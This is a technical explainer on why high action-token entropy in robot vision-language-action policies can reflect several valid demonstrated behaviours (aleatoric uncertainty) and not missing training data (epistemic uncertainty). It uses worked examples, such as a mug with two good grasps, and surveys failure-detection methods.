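# Multimodal demonstrations and the confusion of action-token entropy with epistemic uncertainty in robot policies

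## Robot policies that output actions as tokens

A robot policy is the learned function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Some policies choose movements much as a language model chooses words, by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, picking one, and repeating. The entropy of those probabilities measures how spread out they are. Engineers often treat high entropy as a warning that the robot is in a situation its training did not cover, but it is also common when people demonstrated the same task in several good ways. A policy that has learned well from those demonstrations spreads its probability over all of those ways, and the robot may be safe despite the high entropy. Entropy can also stay low in a situation the training did not cover.

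To teach a robot arm a task by demonstration, a person steers it through the task while a computer records the camera images, the arm's position and the commands. A neural network, the policy, is then trained to output the recorded commands when given the recorded images. This is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of this kind that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the corn in the pot". Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

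### From a movement to tokens

Movements are continuous and a vocabulary is discrete, so a policy that outputs actions as tokens needs a way to convert between them. In OpenVLA, an action consists of seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and uses the bin number as the action token. These bins replace the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the network can output a bin number where it would previously have output a rare piece of text.

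The network predicts the seven tokens one after another, each in the light of those before it, which is what "autoregressive" means. In the notation of *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), with c for everything the policy observes and q₁, q₂ and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole sequence is

p(q₁, …, q_L | c) = p(q₁ | c) · p(q₂ | q₁, c) · … · p(q_L | q₁, …, q_{L−1}, c).

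If the first token sends the hand to the left, the probabilities for the second are those that suit a hand moving left.

Binning each number separately works badly when commands come fast. Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one step. For a two-armed robot that folds shirts at 50 commands a second, a one-second chunk is 700 tokens, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz et al., 2025) reports that policies trained on such tokens made no progress on shirt folding. Its method compresses the chunk first. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG applies to images, rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding removes the faint waves, and byte-pair encoding, a compression method common in language models, merges frequent combinations into single tokens. This reduces the 700 tokens to 53. The policy π0-FAST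 combines this tokenizer with π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

With this scheme, a token no longer stands for one number in one action. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out in *INSIGHT* that the number of tokens also varies from chunk to chunk. Pertsch and colleagues put the lowest-frequency components first, so early tokens set the overall shape of the movement and later ones add detail. Spread in the distribution over an early token may therefore reflect different routes, while spread over a late token may reflect only small variations in the motion.

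### Token entropy

At every token the network produces a complete probability distribution, and its entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all possible action tokens and p is the probability of each. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A policy that puts all its probability on one token has H = −1 · ln 1 = 0. An even split between two tokens gives H = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A 90–10 split gives 0.33, and an even spread over all 256 of OpenVLA's bins gives 5.55, the most those bins allow.

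Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the action bins, not on how far apart the bins are. An even split between two neighbouring bins has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as an even split between two bins at opposite ends of the table.

Since an action has several tokens, a monitor has to combine several entropies. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses both the maximum and the mean, which can differ greatly. If OpenVLA splits its probability evenly between two values for one of its seven tokens and is certain of the other six, the maximum is 0.69 nats and the mean is 0.10. In a chunk of 30 tokens, the mean would fall to 0.02. High entropy also may not be visible in the robot's motion, because in the set-up of Karli and colleagues, for example, π0-FAST always takes the most probable token and the arm can move without hesitation.

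The practice of interpreting entropy as doubt comes from work on language models, where high token entropy can indicate that an answer is invented. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. Their intuition is that higher uncertainty means lower confidence, which often leads to poor execution. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, which seems right because the entropy formula doesn't guarantee it.

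### A mug with two good grasps

Suppose a robot can reach a mug equally well from the left or the right. Half of the demonstrators reached from the left and half from the right, and all of them lifted the mug easily. A policy that imitates them faithfully gives each side a probability of one half at the token that determines the side, so the entropy at that token is 0.69 nats.

Researchers call such demonstrations multimodal. A mode here is a peak in the distribution of actions, so "multimodal" means that there are several ways to act. Elsewhere in AI, the word usually refers to several kinds of input, such as images and text. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) describes a multimodal dataset as one that may contain multiple valid actions for the same observation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, mentions a cup that a robot can grasp by its handle or its rim.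 In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add the choices of which object to pick up first and whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

A good policy keeps these ways separate, because averaging a left grasp and a right grasp drives the hand into the middle of the mug. *ElevateHead* (2026) measured how much averaging hurts in a simple two-dimensional task where a policy had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. When the demonstrations showed only one way around, policies that sample from a learned distribution did about as well as a policy that averages. When they showed two, the sampling policies' success rate was 72 percentage points higher, though with only five training runs the confidence interval ran from 32 to 93. The gap vanished when the average of the two ways also led to the goal. On established robot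 benchmarks, *ElevateHead* could not predict the gap from how multimodal the data were, so the toy result can't be used to estimate how much averaging would hurt elsewhere. It does show why designers want a policy that can spread its probability over several modes.

The left–right split is aleatoric uncertainty, meaning spread in the demonstrated actions themselves, and more recordings of the mug would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, and relevant new demonstrations would reduce it. For example, if someone swaps the mug for a teapot of a shape that no demonstration contained, a few dozen recordings with teapots might be all the policy needs. An operator who has to decide when to step in cares mainly about epistemic uncertainty.

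### From a score to an alarm

A monitor computes a failure score, such as token entropy, throughout a rollout (one complete attempt at a task). When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. In *SAFE* (2025), the robot then aborts the task or a human takes over.

Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so many methods set the threshold from successful rollouts alone, using a technique called conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives an example with 19 successful rollouts and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is the highest score reached in any of the 19 rollouts. If a twentieth successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so it has a 1-in-20 chance of being the highest and causing a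 false alarm. This holds for any shape of score distribution. Because each peak is taken over the whole rollout, the guarantee also covers the whole rollout. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states it as a bound on the probability of a false alarm at any point during a new successful rollout.

This guarantee does not cover missed failures, as Römer and colleagues acknowledge for their 2025 detector. A score that never changed would satisfy the bound but detect no failures. Successful rollouts in which the score peaks high, for instance when the robot could go either left or right, also raise the threshold.

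The guarantee also depends on new rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why they may not: a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware, drifting sensors. When *SAFE* set thresholds on some tasks and applied them to others, its detector's false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. Karli and colleagues instead used conformal prediction to cap missed calls for help at 20%, which requires labelled examples of a robot in need of help and does not cap false alarms.

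### How researchers judge a detector

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and fails 10 times, and a detector raises an alarm in 8 of the 10 failures and 18 of the 90 successes. Recall, the share of failures that trigger an alarm, is 80%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8 out of 26, or 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successes without an alarm, is also 80%. Because failures are rare, a detector can have high balanced accuracy even when most of its alarms are false. Karli and colleagues found similar recall and precision, 82% and 32%, for an entropy threshold they tested under familiar conditions on single steps that an expert had labelled.

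All three figures depend on the choice of threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the probability that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. Researchers commonly compute it from the peak score of each rollout, but this can favour scores that simply rise with time. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing attempt run to the time limit, so a score that only counted seconds would reach 100%. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. Römer and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that scores summed over a whole rollout separate failures from successes mostly because failed rollouts are longer.

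### Policies without action tokens

Many leading VLAs no longer output actions as tokens. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, write that the field has "largely converged" on flow matching, which turns random noise into continuous actions. Training mixes a demonstrated action chunk A with a noise sample ε as (1−τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure demonstration). The network learns the velocity from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. At run time it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in a few steps; *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, takes four. With the mug, some noise samples end in a left grasp and others in a right grasp. The policy outputs a list of numbers without their probability, and calculating that probability afterwards takes too much computation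 to be practical for high-dimensional outputs.

Token entropy therefore applies directly only to the autoregressive family. Researchers are still developing that family, and *ActionPiece* (2026) is one of several newer tokenizers. Pertsch and colleagues' π0-FAST matched the flow-based π0 with a fifth of the training compute, although it needed about 750 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 100 for π0. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that generates actions by flow matching, while its vision-language backbone learns from FAST tokens. Valle and colleagues even computed token entropy for diffusion-based VLAs, which also start from noise, by taking a discrete representation from an earlier stage of the model, though the robot does not execute those tokens.

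For flow-matching policies, a common substitute for token entropy is to draw several action chunks from the same observation and measure how far apart they lie. *SAFE*, for instance, includes a baseline that draws ten chunks and takes their total variance. Like token entropy, this spread can be large either because the demonstrations contain several good actions or because the policy has high epistemic uncertainty. If the two good grasps lie 4 centimetres to either side of the mug's centre, an even mix of them has a sideways variance of 16 square centimetres. Samples scattered evenly over a strip 14 centimetres wide have almost the same variance, though many of them would miss both grasps.

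## How several valid demonstrations raise token entropy

A policy that outputs tokens learns by predicting the tokens in the demonstrations. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often the demonstrators chose each token, so it learns to reproduce the 0.69 nats of entropy at the mug.

### The training loss and its minimum

For each recorded observation c, the policy gives every token q a probability π(q | c). The loss on that example is −ln π(q | c), where q is the token in the recording. The loss is 0 if the policy gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for 1 in 100. Now let p(q | c) be the share of demonstrations in which token q follows observation c. The average loss is the cross-entropy

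L = −Σ p ln π,

where the sum runs over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p ln p splits it into two parts:

L = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/π) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' own choices, which training cannot change. KL(p ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators'. Training can reduce this divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals p. The best possible policy therefore copies p exactly and keeps all of the demonstrators' entropy. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) defines behaviour cloning by the same divergence, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

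In the mug example, a policy that puts 90% of its probability on the left has a loss of −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1 = 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split, and the difference of 0.51 is the divergence. The 90–10 policy has lower entropy (0.33 nats) and looks more confident, but it imitates the demonstrations less accurately. A policy that gave the right side zero probability would have an infinite loss.

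### Two grasps over six bins

People who choose the same side don't all aim at exactly the same spot. Suppose one token encodes the sideways position of the grasp and each side covers three neighbouring bins. On either side, half of the demonstrators hit the middle bin and a quarter hit each of the outer ones. The entropy within one side is

−(¼ ln ¼ + ½ ln ½ + ¼ ln ¼) = 1.04 nats.

The choice of side adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the token has an entropy of 1.73 nats. The two parts add because the left and right grasps share no bins. With m equally common ways to act, the choice contributes ln m nats.

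A policy with no clear preference might instead spread its probability evenly over six neighbouring bins, some of which would drive the hand into the mug. Its entropy would be ln 6, or 1.79 nats, which is only 0.06 nats higher than that of the policy with two good grasps. An alarm threshold would have to fall within that gap to separate the two. The gap also depends on how consistent the demonstrators were. It would disappear if those on each side had used their three bins equally often, because the entropy of the two good grasps would then be ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6. The spread within one grasp would still be smaller than the single broad spread, and some later scores use this difference.

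### Which token carries the entropy

The entropy of a whole sequence follows the chain rule:

H(q₁, …, q_L) = H(q₁) + H(q₂ | q₁) + … + H(q_L | q₁, …, q_{L−1}).

Each term is the average entropy of a token given the tokens before it. If the first token for the mug encoded only the side and the next one the exact bin, their entropies would be 0.69 and 1.04 nats, and the total would again be 1.73. Suppose the wrist must also turn one way for a left grasp and the other way for a right grasp. The wrist angle is as uncertain as the side until the policy chooses a side. That choice determines the angle, so the wrist token adds no entropy. A policy that predicted all its tokens independently would show 0.69 nats for both the side and wrist tokens, and could combine a left grasp with the wrist angle for a right one.

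The entropy of the choice therefore appears at the first token that reveals the side, and the tokenizer determines which token that is. *TOAST* (2026) describes two ways to arrange a binned action chunk. One lists all coordinates for each time step in turn. The other lists one coordinate across all time steps, then the next coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate is forward motion, which is the same for both grasps, and the second is sideways motion, which differs from the first time step onward. In a chunk of 16 time steps, the choice of side then appears at token 2 in the first arrangement and at token 17 in the second.

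Token entropy also depends on the tokenizer. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compares tokenizers on the same demonstrations with the same underlying vision-language model. The estimated token entropy at each position was 0.75 bits (0.52 nats) lower with a tokenizer based on the discrete cosine transform than with the alternative. The policy's loss on one task was also lower, at 3.42 nats per token compared with 3.51. An entropy threshold chosen for one tokenizer may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same robot and demonstrations.

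Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, tested how many tokens it takes to settle a choice in π0-FAST. They arranged four coloured blocks around a bowl and told the robot to put "the block" in the bowl, without saying which. They overwrote the first tokens of the policy's output with tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks, and let the policy complete the sequence. The arm delivered the intended block in 38% of trials with one overwritten token and in every trial with two. When they overwrote two later tokens instead, the arm still put a block in the bowl, but it was less often the intended one, which fits the coarse-to-fine order of FAST tokens.

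Chan and Kao overwrote the policy's first two tokens. Entropy was low at the next token, then rose again and fell only later in the sequence, so fixing the direction did not determine the rest of the movement. Entropy may behave differently when the policy generates the first tokens itself.

Entropy also falls from one chunk to the next once the policy commits to a side. After the hand has moved to the left of the mug, the camera image shows it there, and the demonstrations that pass through this position continue to the left. The 0.69 nats for the choice of side disappear, and the 1.04 nats for the exact spot remain. Entropy therefore peaks briefly at the decision point, where the demonstrations branch into several valid continuations, and this peak can trigger a false alarm.

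### Why demonstrations differ

In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) attribute the variety in human demonstrations to personal preference, noise, differences in skill and different approaches to a problem. They counted the valid ways to succeed at each simulated task in their benchmark, D3IL. The last column of the table is the logarithm of that count, which is the entropy of the choice when all ways are equally common.

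| D3IL task | What the demonstrators vary | Valid ways | Entropy of the choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Route past six obstacles | 24 | 3.18 |
| Aligning | Pushing a hollow box from inside or outside | 2 | 0.69 |
| Pushing | How two blocks go to two target zones | 4 | 1.39 |
| Sorting six blocks | Order of the colours | 20 | 3.00 |
| Stacking three blocks | Order of the blocks | 6 | 1.79 |

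These totals build up over a whole rollout. For instance, three red and three blue blocks allow twenty colour sequences. At each step the robot chooses between red and blue, which adds at most 0.69 nats.

Differences in speed are a less obvious source of token entropy. If two operators move along the same path and one is twice as fast, their commands at each time step differ by a factor of two and fall into different bins. The policy's action distribution then has two peaks for a single path. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that speed differences between experts confuse policy learning, and that removing them from the data brought substantial gains.

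Pauses have a similar effect. Suppose a demonstrator holds the arm still for nine frames and pushes in the tenth. The images look almost the same, so nine out of ten examples show no motion and one shows a push, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. A policy without memory that always takes the most probable token would never push. *HiPolicy* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that got stuck in this way. Shutting a microwave door takes force, and people often paused before the final push. Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that generates actions from noise, left the door slightly open in all ten trials. The paper's own method, which predicts actions at several time scales at once, closed it every time.

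Operators may also see things that the robot's cameras do not. Hejna and colleagues show that the entropy of the actions given the robot's observation is at least as large as the information that the hidden fact carries about the action. Suppose an object behind a box is equally often on the left and on the right, and the operator always reaches for the correct side. The policy learns an even split between the two reaches, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce this entropy, so it is aleatoric. But aleatoric entropy is harmless only if all the alternatives are valid in the current situation. Here only one reach is correct on any given attempt, so a robot that picks a side at random will fail half of the time.

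### Loose motion and precise motion

Left and right grasps are separate modes, but a hand crossing open air has a continuous range of good paths. This range can raise token entropy much more than a choice between two grasps. An even spread over 20 neighbouring bins gives 3.00 nats, the same as a choice among 20 equally likely sorting orders. Variation in the path can also raise the entropy of several tokens in the same action, whereas the choice of side adds to the action's total entropy only once, by the chain rule.

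*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured how action entropy varies over the course of a task. For every frame of a demonstration, they drew many action chunks from a trained policy and estimated the entropy from the density of the samples. Entropy was mostly high while the hand approached an object or carried it through the air. It was low while the robot picked up a yoghurt bottle, passed chopsticks from one hand to the other or lined them up with a narrow gap. It was also low while the gripper withdrew from a plate that it could have knocked over. The gripper was empty by then, so low entropy seems to reflect the need for precision rather than contact as such.

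The researchers then used the entropy measurements to make robots faster. In most tasks, they kept every second frame of the demonstrations where entropy was low and every fourth where it was high, then trained a new policy on the result. In a simulated task of passing a cube between two arms, one type of policy improved from 72% success to 81%, while the average successful attempt shrank from 291 steps to 121. Keeping every third frame throughout gave almost the same speed, 126 steps, but only 47% success. On an insertion task, the entropy-based method had a 30% success rate, compared with 7% for keeping every third frame. This is good evidence that high entropy in these tasks marked moments when the robot could be less precise and still succeed.

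Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea while the robot is running. *HiPolicy* samples 100 action chunks in parallel. It takes coarse, fast steps when their entropy is high and switches to fine control when it is low. Over five simulated tasks, this shortened the average attempt from 139 steps to 100, while success fell from 45% to 41%.

*HiPolicy* calculates the entropy by fitting a single bell curve to the samples and computing ln(σ√(2πe)), where σ is their standard deviation. Like the variance, this formula depends only on the samples' spread, so it gives about 2.8 both for the two mug grasps and for samples scattered over a 14-centimetre strip.

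Both papers measured the entropy of continuous actions. The same variety in the demonstrations should raise token entropy too, since it spreads the recorded actions over more bins, but neither paper tested this.

### When a policy keeps only one way

The derivation assumes that the training data include many demonstrators' actions for the same observation. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each image comes with a single recorded action. For that image, p is 1 for one token and 0 for all others, so H(p) is zero. A large enough network can then bring the loss close to zero by memorising the recorded grasp for each image. It will spread its probability over both grasps only if it generalises across similar images.

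Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues show this in an artificial task with four equally common ways to act (*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, 2026). They kept the dataset at 1,000 recorded actions and varied the number of actions per observation. With one action per observation, the policy kept to one of the four ways at each training observation, and its entropy was 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 actions per observation, its entropy was 1. A single action per observation also raised the entropy once the dataset had grown to 100,000 actions, because the policy then generalised across observations.

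Established benchmarks seem to be closer to the sparse case. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled actions from flow-matching policies at moments where they expected several modes, such as at the symmetry axis of a T-shaped block that the robot can push around either side. They found single clusters. Replacing the sampled action with the average of many samples lowered success on that task only from 97% to 95%, whereas averaging two distinct routes should have lowered it much more. They think the policies probably didn't show several modes because there were too few demonstrations for such high-dimensional observations.

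Sparse data may not be the only reason policies favour some of the demonstrated ways of doing a task. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies usually concentrate on one or a few of these ways even when every training batch contains a balanced mix of them. It attributes this to the random pairing of noise samples with actions during training. Token policies are trained with cross-entropy, which involves no such pairing, so this explanation does not apply to them. Memorisation, however, can affect both kinds of policy.

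A policy whose action distribution has a single peak at each step can still behave differently from one rollout to the next. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) found that the actions of two large flow-matching policies were close to a single bell curve at fixed observations. With one policy's output replaced by a bell curve, the robot still packed lunch containers in two different orders from the same start, though only 3 of its 32 attempts succeeded. Small random deviations early in a rollout can lead to different situations later. In such a policy, varied demonstrations need not produce a visible spike in entropy at any one step.

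### Variety as a merit and as a fault

D3IL gives policies a higher score for varied behaviour. Jia and colleagues run a policy many times, record which valid way of doing the task it follows each time, and compute the entropy of the distribution over those ways. They take the logarithm to the base of the number of ways, so this behaviour entropy is 0 if the robot always does the same thing and 1 if it uses all ways equally often. They collected about the same number of demonstrations for each way, so a perfect imitator would score about 1. They also compute the entropy separately for each starting position and average the results, because a robot could otherwise score well by always going left from one position and always right from another.

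Their results show that a policy can have much higher behaviour entropy than another and fail about as often. In the Pushing task, a deterministic transformer that received the object positions succeeded in 86% of attempts with an entropy of 0, while a diffusion policy with the same type of transformer succeeded in 85% with an entropy of 0.86. In the Aligning task, the success rates were 83% and 84%, and the entropies 0 and 0.66. Behaviour entropy describes whole rollouts and is not token entropy, but the diffusion policy was clearly using several ways to act.

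High behaviour entropy can also come from a bad policy. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) treats higher entropy on D3IL as better, but it reports competitive entropy for an ordinary imitation policy at the third box of the stacking task. That policy rarely succeeded with even the first two boxes, so the paper suggests that the policy's actions at the third may have been random.

Researchers who select training data often prefer demonstrations with less variety. Hejna and colleagues propose DemInf, a method that scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between states and actions:

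I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is high when the dataset as a whole contains many different actions. H(A | S) is the average entropy of the action given the state, and it sets the minimum of the training loss. On this view, the actions in a good demonstration depend strongly on the state and are easy to predict from it. Hejna and colleagues argue that a policy can fit such actions more accurately, especially when there are few modes, and that hidden information then has less influence on the data.

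DemInf was tested on RoboMimic, a benchmark for which three groups of operators with different skill levels recorded the same tasks. On a can-moving task, a policy trained on the demonstrations DemInf selected did over 10% better than one trained on all of them. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better, perhaps because this harder task needed the additional data.

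Unpredictable actions were a useful sign of poor quality in the pen task because the operator deliberately dropped objects, took detours or moved jerkily in half of the demonstrations. These results do not show that a second good grasp is harmful. In D3IL, by contrast, every counted way of doing a task is a legitimate solution. Removing one of two good grasps may well make a small dataset easier to learn, and it would lower the policy's entropy at the mug by 0.69 nats, but it would give the policy no more data about teapots. Low H(A | S) does not guarantee quality either, since a robot that stands still is very predictable. Hejna and colleagues therefore recommend removing pauses before using their score.

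One of their measurements seems to contradict *DemoSpeedup*. In skilled operators' demonstrations of placing a nut on a peg, the estimated mutual information was high during free motion and lowest around the grasp. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting exactly when the gripper closes. Mutual information differs from entropy because it also depends on how varied the actions are across the dataset. Still, a grasp can be precise in position and variable in timing. In a policy like OpenVLA, which has a separate token for the gripper, entropy could then be low at the position tokens and high at the gripper token during the same grasp.

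## Why a single action distribution cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty

At the mug, the policy's entropy is 0.69 nats because half the demonstrators reached from the left and half from the right. A policy trained without teapots may also split its probability evenly between left and right when a teapot appears, which gives the same entropy. The two distributions are identical, so any score computed from the distribution alone, such as the entropy, the variance or the probability of the top token, is the same in both cases.

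### Splitting the total

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. People who speak no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the next toss of a coin. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but they have no similar way to find out how the coin will land. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes epistemic uncertainty in robot policies as uncertainty about which actions the training demonstrations imply in a given situation. It counts both variety among valid demonstrations and chance in how objects behave on contact as aleatoric.

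Putting numbers on the two kinds takes more than one model. Suppose a laboratory trains the same policy many times from different random starting weights. Each run ends with weights θ that fit the demonstrations about equally well, and with its own distribution p_θ over the next action token q. Let p̄ be the average of these distributions. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = E_θ[H(p_θ)] + I(q; θ),

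where E_θ is the average over the plausible models. (Strictly, this average runs over all possible weights in proportion to their probability given the data, which a handful of training runs can only approximate.) H(p̄) is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the plausible models is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(q; θ) between the token and the weights is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it is the amount by which the entropy would fall, on average, if someone revealed the correct weights. Römer and colleagues, in their 2026 work on flow-based policies, also write it as an expected disagreement, E_θ[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)], which is zero when all plausible models give the same distribution.

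The table illustrates this with two models, giving each model's probabilities for a left and a right grasp. All uncertainties are in nats.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the total uncertainty is the same in each. When one model gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), all of the uncertainty is epistemic, yet each model alone has an entropy of zero, so the token probabilities of a robot running only one of them show no uncertainty.

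A deployed policy normally has one set of weights, so p̄ and p_θ are the same distribution and the mutual information is zero, however little data the policy was trained on. More generally, *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to any agent that works with a single predictive distribution, because such an agent treats that distribution as precisely known.

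Averaging the predictions of many models and keeping only the average does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The average probability of heads is one half for both, so we cannot tell the coins apart from the average alone.

The same split exists for continuous actions, with variance in place of entropy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) writes the total variance as the average variance within each plausible model plus the variance between the models' mean actions. If good grasps lie 4 centimetres to either side of the mug's centre, two models that each choose left and right equally often have 16 square centimetres of variance within them and none between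 them. If one model always goes left and the other always goes right, all 16 square centimetres are between them. Drawing ten action chunks from one flow-matching policy measures only the variance within that policy, so this common substitute for token entropy also misses the variance between models.

### Four cases

A monitor must handle four combinations of scene and output. In the examples below, the action token encodes only the side of the grasp.

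| Case | Example | Policy's output | Entropy (nats) | High-entropy alarm | Training data missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar scene, one demonstrated way | Mug beside a wall, always grasped from the left | (1, 0) | 0 | No | No |
| B: familiar scene, several demonstrated ways | Mug in the open, grasped from both sides | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| C: unfamiliar scene, confident policy | Teapot that the policy treats like the mug beside the wall | (1, 0) | 0 | No | Yes |
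| D: unfamiliar scene, spread-out policy | Teapot for which the policy favours neither side | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |

Raw entropy flags B and D, but an operator who wants to know where training data are missing needs a signal that flags C and D.

How much this hurts depends on how common each case is. Suppose that every attempt in a familiar scene succeeds and every attempt in an unfamiliar one fails. Let b be the share of familiar attempts that belong to case B, and d the share of unfamiliar attempts that belong to case D. If ties count as half, the ROC-AUC of raw entropy is

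½ + (d − b)/2.

When b and d are equal, entropy does no better than chance. With d at 80% and b at 20%, the ROC-AUC is 80%, so entropy looks like a useful detector. If the same policy then moves to tasks with many valid ways to act, and b rises to 80%, the ROC-AUC drops to 50% even though the policy behaves the same in unfamiliar scenes.

This would explain why token entropy sometimes works. Keller and colleagues note that biases in trained networks can make a single model's entropy correlate with how well the training data cover a situation, which corresponds to a high d. They regard this agreement as indirect, since the entropy still does not represent uncertainty about the one function the model has learned.

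Real rollouts also don't always follow the formula. An attempt in case C can succeed because the teapot happens to have a handle where a mug would, and a well-practised grasp can slip in case A. A signal that flagged C and D perfectly would therefore detect missing data, but it would predict failure only to the extent that missing data cause it.

### What one action per scene leaves open

The output for the teapot can't reveal that data is missing, because the training loss adds up errors only on recorded scenes, and none of those scenes contains a teapot. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same training loss even if one gives (1, 0) for the teapot and the other gives (0.5, 0.5).

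*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains a related problem that exists within the range of the training data. Two hypothetical collections of mug scenes illustrate it. In the free-choice collection, every mug has two good sides, and half of the demonstrators choose each. In the one-sided collection, each mug has only one good side, the left for half of the mugs and the right for the others. The demonstrators can see which side is good and always choose it. Three premises imply that the policy's output is the same for both collections.

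The dataset holds one action per scene, so half of the records show a left grasp and half show a right grasp, whichever collection they come from.

Johnson and colleagues describe the network as sorting inputs into groups and giving one prediction for each group. The policy does not distinguish the scenes within a group. For example, a small crack in the handle might show which side is good, but the network may not have learned to use it.

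Training matches predictions to frequencies, so the predicted probability of a left grasp approaches one half in both collections. A model whose predictions match the frequencies is calibrated.

The policy therefore outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every mug in either collection. This is correct for the free-choice collection but wrong for every mug in the one-sided collection, where the true probability of a left grasp is either 0 or 1 and a robot that picks a side at random will fail half of the time. A calibration check does not reveal the error, since half of all grasps do go left. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) makes the same argument about X-rays. A predicted 50% probability that a bone needs a cast is consistent with both a set of truly ambiguous scans and an even mix of clear cases that the model cannot tell apart.

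The argument's most questionable premise is that the policy cannot distinguish the scenes. With a larger network or more data, the policy might detect the crack in the handle. Its predictions would then move towards 0 and 1, which would show that the earlier uncertainty was epistemic. If the predictions stay at one half, the mugs may have two good sides, or the network may still be missing the crack.

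Another approach is to assume that similar scenes call for similar actions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that machine learning usually has at most one observation at each exact input and needs such assumptions to estimate probabilities. Under this assumption, a left grasp and a right grasp in two nearly identical images would be evidence that either side is acceptable. This works for ordinary mugs but fails for the cracked ones, where a tiny visual difference determines the correct side. According to Johnson and colleagues, one answer per input cannot in general show how far a model is from the true distribution without some assumption about that distribution.

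### Two answers to the same scene

If two demonstrators grasp the same mug independently, they always choose the same side in the one-sided collection. In the free-choice collection they do so half of the time, because left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right each make up a quarter of the pairs. The chance that ten free-choice pairs all match is 1 in 1,024, so a few pairs would be enough to distinguish the collections.

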